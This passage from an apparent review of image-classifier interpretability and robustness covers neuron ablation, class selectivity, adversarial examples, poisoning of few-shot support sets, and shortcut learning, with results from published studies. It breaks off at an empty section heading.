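Morcos and colleagues tested whether dropout, which switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, prevents networks from depending on single units. They trained MNIST networks with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. Deleting units up to the fraction used in training did little harm, even to networks trained on random labels. Beyond that fraction, networks trained on random labels failed much sooner than those trained on true labels.

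This is probably because a network trained with dropout stores the same information in several units, but training encourages only as many copies as the dropout fraction requires. Deleting a larger fraction of units then destroys every copy of some information.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread across a batch of images. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were substantially more robust to deletion than networks trained without it, even though batch normalisation itself removes no units.

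### Are "cat neurons" more important?

Some units respond strongly to one class and weakly to all others. In DeepMind's summary for general readers, Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, call them "cat neurons". The study measures this property with a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

Here m_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and m_rest is its average activation for all other classes. If these are 3 and 1, the index is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class has an index of 0, and one that responds to only one class has an index of 1.

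Selective units were no more important to overall performance than other units. In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units may mislead researchers about how a network works.

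The index can be low for a unit that carries a lot of information about the class. Suppose one unit outputs 1 for five of ten equally common classes and 0 for the others. Its index is (1 − 0.44) / (1 + 0.44) = 0.38. A unit that outputs 1 for a single class has an index of 1, yet it carries less information about the class on average (0.47 bits against 1 bit), because most of the time it only rules out one class in ten. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which also counts information about many classes, and got similar results. Batch normalisation lowered units' selectivity but raised their mutual information.

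### Losses that the average hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a selective unit's effect. They studied, among other networks, an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points, but a loss of that size in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

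For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some large drops will occur by chance when one picks the worst-hit of 365 classes for every unit. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random mixtures of units in the same way, which lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing individual units did.

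They confirmed that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the largest loss in any one class. The two studies are therefore compatible. The bed unit matters to a user who needs the network to recognise bedrooms, even though it has little effect on overall accuracy.

### Training networks without selective units

Both studies examined networks that had been trained with every unit in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units at all. They changed the training objective instead:

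loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

With a negative α, training penalises selectivity, and with a positive α it rewards it.

| Network and dataset | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Up 2 points, from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold | Down about 2 points |
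| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 5-fold | Down 0.5 points |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, eventually to about 25% in the ResNet18. Penalising selectivity made even the most selective mixture of units that could be found less selective, so the penalty had not just moved selectivity from single units into mixtures.

These results don't contradict the losses that Zhou and colleagues found, because a network may depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if another network learns to recognise them without one.

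If networks can do without selective units, why does training produce so many? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found a partial answer in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data and soon fell, except in the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers from the start of training made the final network less accurate, but starting the penalty after one pass or later made little difference. The selective units in those layers therefore seem to be left over from an early stage of training when they were useful.

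In the early and middle layers of the fully trained networks, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random. In the last group of layers it did more damage, whereas Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and damage in later layers.

### Relevant units and replaceable units

*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent study, suggests why selectivity predicts overall damage so badly. A channel that is informative about the right answer may still be dispensable because other channels in its layer carry the same information, while a less informative channel may have no substitute.

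They measured a channel's task relevance by its correlation with the network's margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They measured replaceability by how strongly the channel's output varies with its input and how much the channel overlaps with others in the layer. For two channels with correlation ρ, the overlap is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.83 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.005 for a correlation of 0.1.

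In three convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-100, the correlation between a channel's task relevance and its response to the input averaged 0.012, down from about 0.7 before training. Measures of replaceability were better than task relevance at predicting which channels one could remove with little harm to performance, though in VGG-16 the size of a channel's weights was the best single predictor. The replaceability measures rely mainly on linear correlations, so they could miss a substitute that carries the same information in a different form.

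In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) remove groups of channels that work together. They use integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel in a hidden layer of ResNet-50 raises or lowers the top class score, then look for groups of channels whose contributions rise and fall together across 50,000 images. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most relevant to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on most others. Keeping only the chosen channels left a network that could classify only black widows accurately.

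Groups based on contributions also identified the necessary channels better than groups based on activations. This makes sense because a highly active channel may be evidence against a class.

### Why damage is hard to interpret

Redundancy can hide a unit's importance. Suppose that units A and B carry the same information, and that accuracy is 90% with either of them but 50% with neither. Removing one alone doesn't change accuracy, so both look useless, like the car's two wheels under occlusion. If the network instead needs A and B together, removing either one reduces accuracy from 90% to 50%. Each unit then seems to account for 40 points, although removing both also lowers accuracy by only 40.

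Shapley values, an idea from game theory, deal with such interactions by averaging the effect of removing a unit over all possible removal orders. In the first example, removing A loses nothing if it goes first and 40 points if it goes second, so its value is 20. In the second example, removing A loses 40 points if it goes first and nothing if it goes second, so its value is again 20. Shapley values divide the damage fairly, but they don't distinguish units that can replace each other from units that only work together.

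*Neuron Shapley* (2020) estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of an Inception network. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. A network can therefore be robust to random deletions, the kind Morcos and colleagues used, and still depend heavily on a few units.

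The rest of the network can also compensate for a deleted part. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) measured this in a vision model by comparing the removal of whole blocks of layers with random changes of the same size. The compensation depended on what the block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. Without the random changes as a control, a researcher can mistake the effect of any large disturbance for the effect of losing a particular computation.

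Retraining the network after the removal gives different results again, because it tests whether the network can learn to work without the missing part. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, removed individual weights, which are much smaller than units. Networks that lost the largest 10% of their weights stayed 10–20% below their original accuracy even after retraining. Nearly all the lasting damage came from losing a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1%, and networks recovered almost fully from losing the others.

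*Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports that, in a model that labels sequences, estimates of a part's contribution differed about tenfold between ablating the part and retraining the model without it. Ablation also disrupted a normalisation step that other parts relied on.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several options, including zero, the unit's average, its value on another randomly chosen input, and an optimised constant. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with the average did more damage than replacing them with zero. This may be because many units output zero for most images. A unit that outputs 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest averages 1, a value it never outputs.

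In transformers, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that replacing the parts a prediction depended on had a similar effect whether the replacements were zeros or values from other inputs. But when the researchers kept only those parts and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions stayed the same with zeros and 3% with values from other inputs.

Even a large and reliable drop in performance when a unit is deleted doesn't show what the unit does. A unit that outputs 5 for every image carries no information about any of them, but later layers were trained with that 5 as an input, so setting it to zero could ruin their calculations. Replacing the output with its average, which is also 5, would change nothing.

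*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that what a unit responds to and what it contributes are different questions, and that answering both still doesn't explain how the whole computation is organised. Ablating the bed unit shows that the network needs the unit to recognise many bedrooms. To learn whether the unit detects beds, or just pillows or striped blankets, a researcher would need a probe dataset that varies these separately.

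## What do inputs built to fool a network reveal?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Unlike ablation, this leaves the network unchanged. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let each colour value of each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%, which people hardly notice. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly when the strongest known attacks search for such a change. The true figure could be lower, since a better attack might succeed where these fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard convolutional network classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

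### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is simple addition over many inputs. Take a model whose score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, where every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Now shift each input by 0.01, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. Each shift adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, so together they add 1.0. In general, the score moves by

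ε × m × n

where ε is the size of each shift, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so even tiny shifts can add up to a large change.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its direction is unrelated to the weights. In the example, each input adds either 0.001 or −0.001 by chance, and most of these contributions cancel. The total is typically about √1,000 × 0.001 = 0.03, about a thirtieth of the worst-case total of 1.0. For the photograph, the worst-case shift would be nearly 400 times as effective as noise.

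Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction. People can see the change but can still read the digits. A deeper network got 89.4% of such images wrong. Adversarial training on such images cut the error of a similar network to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

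The argument depends on a deep network behaving almost like a single weighted sum near any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of images, with weights that differ from one region to the next. The study found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. This refutes the strict assumption, but a looser version could hold if the weights differ little between neighbouring regions. In either case, the linear account explains how small changes add up, but not why the network has weights that respond to them.

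### Training on images that all look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the weights respond to real patterns in photographs, which help to predict the label but which people cannot see. They define a feature f as any number computed from an image x. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after the worst allowed change δ to every image:

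average of min over δ of y·f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose feature A is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and feature B is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. An allowed change can move each feature by up to 0.1. For a cat, the worst change lowers A to 0.9 but turns B into −0.05, the value for a dog. Both features predict the label perfectly on ordinary images, but only A is robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it does not favour A over B.

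To test whether real networks use features like B, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the following experiment:

1. They trained a standard network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class and altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class. A dog altered towards "cat" still looked like a dog.
3. They labelled each altered image with its target class, so the dog's label was now "cat".
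4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered test images with the correct labels.

They picked the target at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled "cat". The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and from a simplified version of ImageNet.

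| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the targets are random, what a person sees in an image is almost unrelated to its label, so the new network must have learned mostly from the alterations. What it learned also worked on unaltered photographs, so the alterations towards "cat" must contain patterns that ordinary photographs of cats also contain.

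The fixed rule gives the lower accuracy but the stronger evidence. Under this rule, the visible features consistently point to the wrong label, so a network that learned only from them would classify every dog as a cat and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from something other than the visible features.

This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others, because networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

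A companion experiment tried to remove the non-robust features by rebuilding each training image to keep only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network, but that result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* with pixel changes of up to 8/255, and robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

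If a network relies partly on patterns that people cannot see, an attribution map that highlights only recognisable parts of the object leaves out some of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medicine. In its example, the maps of an adversarially trained network were more stable and made more anatomical sense than those of a standard one.

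### Replies and counterexamples

The online journal Distill published six comments on the experiment in August 2019, and three of them bear directly on the inference.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the alterations could carry faint traces of visible features. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, its correlation with the label is zero, but if every alteration pushes it by 0.1 towards the target class, a network can learn from the weak correlation that results. Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to such traces. The fixed rule guards against this because a push of 0.1 cannot reverse a feature that starts at −1.

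Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any images. He trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. Wallace concluded that both experiments copy knowledge from the first network to the second. In his version, that knowledge is in the labels. For example, a horse on grass labelled "frog" can teach the new network to associate green backgrounds with frogs. In the version by Ilyas and colleagues, the labels are random or follow a fixed rule, so the knowledge can only be in the altered pixels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, add that copying requires the first network to have learned something useful, and this seems right.

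The most damaging counterexample came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same images. These were easy to find, and they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial examples. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds:

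| Adversarial examples used for training | Test images given the correct label | Test images given the label from the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Made to fool one network only | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the second kind, the new network learned to call dogs cats, as a person would from the mislabelled images. It learned nothing useful from the alterations, so an adversarial example need not contain a pattern that predicts the label. Even ordinary adversarial examples led to lower accuracy here than the 43.7% in the original experiment, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on the kind and size of alteration.

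Nakkiran also built a task without non-robust features. A network had to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But a network trained until it memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels caused the weakness.

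Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing the other causes would therefore not solve the problem.

### How useful are the hidden patterns?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the hidden patterns are useful for anything except predicting labels. They made one set of images with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set in four ways, one with labels and three without (for example, by filling in missing patches), and used linear probes to test what the networks had learned. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, robust features kept 79.1% of the accuracy obtained with the original images, and non-robust features kept 30.7%.

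Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that work for one training method than to real properties of objects. But they extracted these features from networks trained with labels, so it isn't surprising that the features work best for that method. Networks trained without labels may use other patterns that people cannot see.

Crawford and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples use features of the data and how often they exploit a "bug" in one network. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. If an altered image also changed the copies' outputs, they counted the alteration as using features, and otherwise as a bug. A sizeable share of the smallest successful alterations were bugs, while most of the larger ones used features. Under flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples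 kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but those made not to transfer to other networks went back to the original label 85.7% of the time.

The method assumes that all copies of a network learn the same features. A useful pattern that only one copy had learned would count as a bug, so the measured share of bugs may be too high.

### Objects in unusual poses

People can recognise a familiar object even when it is turned. *Strike (with) a Pose*, a 2018 paper by Michael Alcorn and colleagues, tested whether networks can too, using three-dimensional models of familiar objects rendered from many angles. Inception recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97% of all possible poses. For example, it classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Of the poses that fooled Inception, 99.9% also fooled AlexNet and 99.4% fooled ResNet-50.

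All three networks had learned from ImageNet, where overturned buses are rare, so the shared failures suggest that the training data is the cause. A later comparison of 38 networks by Amro Abbas and Stéphane Deny supports this. Accuracy fell by 29.5% on average when objects were in unusual poses, but by only 14.5% for the best network, which had trained on far more images.

An adversarial example is very close to an ordinary image, and its success shows that the network's answer depends on patterns people don't see. The network can still be highly accurate on held-out images, since these patterns may predict the label well in all of them. An unusual pose is out-of-distribution data, and a failure on it shows that the network's rule for recognising buses doesn't generalise to views missing from its training images. Such failures can also happen without an attacker, because a camera will sometimes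 record an overturned bus, whereas its random noise is very unlikely to line up with a network's weights and produce an adversarial example.

Resistance to one kind is therefore weak evidence of resistance to the other. Turning a bus on its side changes most pixels by far more than 8/255, so a network could have perfect robust accuracy and still fail to recognise the turned bus. Engstrom and colleagues agree that tiny alterations are a very small part of what a network should withstand. The distinction is not absolute, however. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard networks even on unaltered photographs.

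### Altering what a few-shot learner learns from

An attacker can fool a few-shot learner by altering a query, which affects the answer to that query, as with an ordinary classifier. Altering the support set instead can affect the answer to every query that follows.

Altering a few support images can be enough to fool a prototypical network, because it represents each class by a prototype, the average of its support images' features. Suppose a class has five support images whose features, reduced to a single number, are all 0, and another class has its prototype at 2. A query at 0 belongs to the first class. If a slight alteration to one of the five images moves its feature to 15, the first prototype becomes 15 / 5 = 3. The query is now at a distance of 3 from its own class's prototype and 2 from the other, so the network misclassifies it, even though the query and the other four images are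 unchanged.

In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) measured the effect on Simple CNAPs, a meta-learner that also compares queries with class averages but adjusts its body to each support set. They altered 20% of the support images, each by at most 5% of the brightness range, and tested the model on queries they had not used to choose the alterations.

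| Images | Accuracy with the original support set | Accuracy with 20% of it altered |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 13.5% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 27.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 68.9% |

The reported outcomes for MAML and prototypical networks were similar. Choosing the altered images jointly reduced accuracy the most. Altering them one at a time, as in an attack on an ordinary classifier, reduced accuracy on ImageNet only to 42.8%.

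The joint alterations worked much less well on another network. In a test with half of the support images altered, and by much larger amounts, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 54.5% to 3.6% for the model the researchers had designed the alterations for. For the same kind of learner with a different body, it fell from 40.1% to 28.9%, and altering images one at a time lowered it about as much, to 29.9%. Several attempts to improve the transfer gave the joint alterations no advantage.

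This suggests that the weakness lies mainly in the particular body that computes the features. If it lay in the rule for comparing queries with class averages, the alterations should have worked on any learner with that rule. Some of the harm did carry over, perhaps because the two bodies were trained on the same data. Much more of it carried over when the researchers altered the whole support set.

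*Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) studies a narrower case, in which an attacker alters all the support images of one class to make later queries of that class fail, whichever other classes appear in the task. Because a few-shot learner uses one body for all its tasks, a weakness in how that body represents a class can recur in other tasks that include the class.

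Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, found that the model still grouped the altered images together, and more consistently than ordinary images of the class. So support images can lie close together in the feature space while real members of the class lie elsewhere. Tan and colleagues use this to detect tampering. They smooth some of the support images and check whether the model's comparison with the remaining one changes sharply. A sharp change is less common with unaltered images.

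### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Salvatore and colleagues note that, after more than a decade of research, image classifiers are still far less robust than human vision. Adversarial training remains the main defence, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The 61.6% that Crawford and colleagues measured means that known attacks still succeed on nearly four in ten small photographs. Attacks also fool CLIP, which was trained on captions instead of category labels.

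Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. Slightly activating many overlapping features can add up to a large false signal, much as small pixel changes do in the linear account. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they showed only that adversarial training changed an indirect measure of superposition, so it is unknown how much superposition contributes in real networks.

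Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why small changes can fool a network. They collected images that a network confidently assigned to one class, many of which look like noise to people, and estimated how many independent directions these images vary in. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimated about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, compared with only about 20 for real photographs of a class. A set of images that extends in almost every direction comes close to every other image, so a small change to any dog image would make the network label it "cat". Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust.

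That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers found each image by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. If a small change is enough, the images stay almost as varied as the starting noise, so a high count may partly reflect the vulnerability it is meant to explain. By this measure, even the most robust of the 18 networks remained far from human perception.

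## Why do accurate classifiers fail on new data?

Classifiers fail on ordinary, unaltered photographs as well as on adversarial examples, which require an attacker. A network that recognises cows in fields may miss a cow on a beach, because grass was a reliable sign of a cow in its training photographs. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected many such failures and attributed them to a common cause they call shortcut learning. The network learns a rule that depends on something incidental, so the rule works on the training data and similar data but fails when the incidental feature changes.

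### Shortcuts and overfitting

Shortcut learning differs from overfitting in that a network relying on a shortcut still does well on held-out images from the same source as its training images. An overfitted network classifies its training images correctly but fails on those held-out images, so an ordinary test reveals the problem.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training drawings, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new drawings with the same layout. When stars and moons could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position rather than shape.

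At least three rules fit the training drawings, based on shape, position, or size (the moons were smaller). Accuracy on held-out drawings doesn't show which rule the classifier learned, because all three give the same answers on them. A convolutional network's design would prevent it from learning the position rule, but not from learning to treat grass as a sign of a cow.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

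Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study a shortcut whose cause they knew (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of lakes, oceans or forests. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land.

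A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water is right 95% of the time on new images with the same proportions. Bird and background together define four groups, and the rule scores 100% on the two groups where they match and 0% on the two where they conflict. Another rule might use only the bird and be right 90% of the time in every group. The background rule has the higher average accuracy, 95% to 90%, but the bird rule has the higher worst-group accuracy, which is a rule's accuracy on the group where it does worst, by 90% to 0%.

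Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on these images in two ways. Ordinary training reduces the average error over all images. Their alternative, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), reduces the error on whichever group currently has the highest error. In the test set, each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups were large enough to measure. When averaging the test results, the researchers weighted each group by its share of the training data.

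| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, 300 passes | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, one pass | 93.2% | 86.0% |

After one pass of ordinary training, the network behaved much like the background rule. Longer training helped, but it still misclassified 40% of the worst group. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had probably memorised some of these exceptions without learning to recognise such birds in general. Shortcut learning and overfitting can therefore occur together, even though they are defined separately.

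Group DRO works much better, but it needs a background label for every training image, so someone must suspect that the background could be a problem before training starts.

### Finding a shortcut nobody suspected

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed a way to search for unsuspected shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact watching its trainer's reactions. Their method, SpRAy, has four steps:

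1. Compute a heatmap (an attribution map) for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Sort them into groups with a clustering algorithm, which also indicates how clearly the groups are separated.
4. Have a person look at examples from each group.

They applied it to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. The classifier used Fisher vectors rather than a neural network. This older technique summarises handcrafted features of an image and passes them to a linear classifier. The heatmaps for horses formed four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two highlighted a source tag, a line of copyright text near the bottom of the picture, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth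 of the horse photographs had such a tag.

The heatmaps only suggested that the classifier used the tag, so the researchers edited some photographs to check. In their examples, the classifier no longer recognised a horse after they erased the tag, and it labelled a sports car "horse" after they added one.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a convolutional network, and erasing the tag hardly affected it. Yet the two models scored almost the same for horses on the benchmark, 80.45 and 81.60 out of 100, so the scores did not reveal the difference. They think the convolutional network was less vulnerable because it had already learned about animals from ImageNet, which is larger and more varied. The Fisher vector classifier also computes separate features for different areas of the image, which makes it easy to learn about a tag that is always in the same corner.

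The convolutional network also relied on a shortcut. To make photographs square, the researchers had filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Filling the strips differently strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand, and found it only after the clustering.

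### Pneumonia and the hospital

A shortcut can make a diagnostic system look more accurate than it will be at a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but in 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

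A convolutional network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

Much of the AUC of 0.931 could come from recognising the hospital. Most of the pneumonia cases were from Mount Sinai and most of the other X-rays were from the NIH, so simply scoring every Mount Sinai X-ray higher than every NIH X-ray achieves an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the labels on the images that mark the patient's left or right side.

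Zech and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether networks use the hospital to predict pneumonia, since being able to identify the hospital doesn't prove that they do. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, but varied the rate at each hospital. Networks trained with a roughly tenfold difference in rates between the hospitals did better than a network trained with equal rates on new X-rays from these hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana. Only the hospitals' rates had changed, so this is good evidence that networks exploit such differences.

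The size of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is less certain. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Differences in labelling could also account for part of the gap, because human curators labelled the X-rays in Indiana while the other two sites used automatic analysis of the written reports. Performance was significantly worse at an outside hospital in three of the study's five comparisons.

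### Traces of the camera

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies traces that, unlike a source tag or a label on an X-ray, are largely invisible to people. Cameras leave slight patterns in the pixels that depend on the camera model, the aperture and other settings, and later processing such as JPEG compression leaves more. A classifier can use these traces as shortcuts because different subjects tend to be photographed with different equipment and settings. Among captioned photographs from the web, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

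The researchers measured the association between JPEG settings and categories with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The association was weak in ImageNet, at 0.047 in the usual version with 1,000 categories and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000. They then compared networks trained on each version, using one convolutional architecture and three kinds of transformer. Linear probes could recover the traces from all of the networks, and did so more accurately from those trained on the larger version. But the versions also differ in size and categories, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the cause.

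A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, and trained a ResNet-50 for each value of p. At p = 0, probes identified the JPEG setting barely better than chance. As p increased, the probes became better at identifying both the JPEG setting and traces that nobody had manipulated, such as the make of camera.

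Strong correlations lowered accuracy on ordinary test images and raised it on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images. Weak correlations did not noticeably affect accuracy on ordinary test images.

To find out whether the traces alter decisions, the researchers classified each test image by the labels of the most similar training images. In one condition, training images of the correct class had the same processing as the test image, and all others had different processing. The other condition reversed this. A network unaffected by processing would be equally accurate in both conditions. Instead, accuracy differed, even for networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, and the gap grew with p. The researchers found a similar result for photographs from different types of camera when they varied the correlations in sets of 6.4 million captioned images.

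The traces can change a decision, though this test was designed to give them as much influence as possible. The effect is presumably smaller in a normal collection, because every class contains images with many kinds of processing. Training on images with random colour changes, blur and greyscale conversion made the networks much less sensitive to both camera and processing traces.

### Is there a layer that holds the shortcut?

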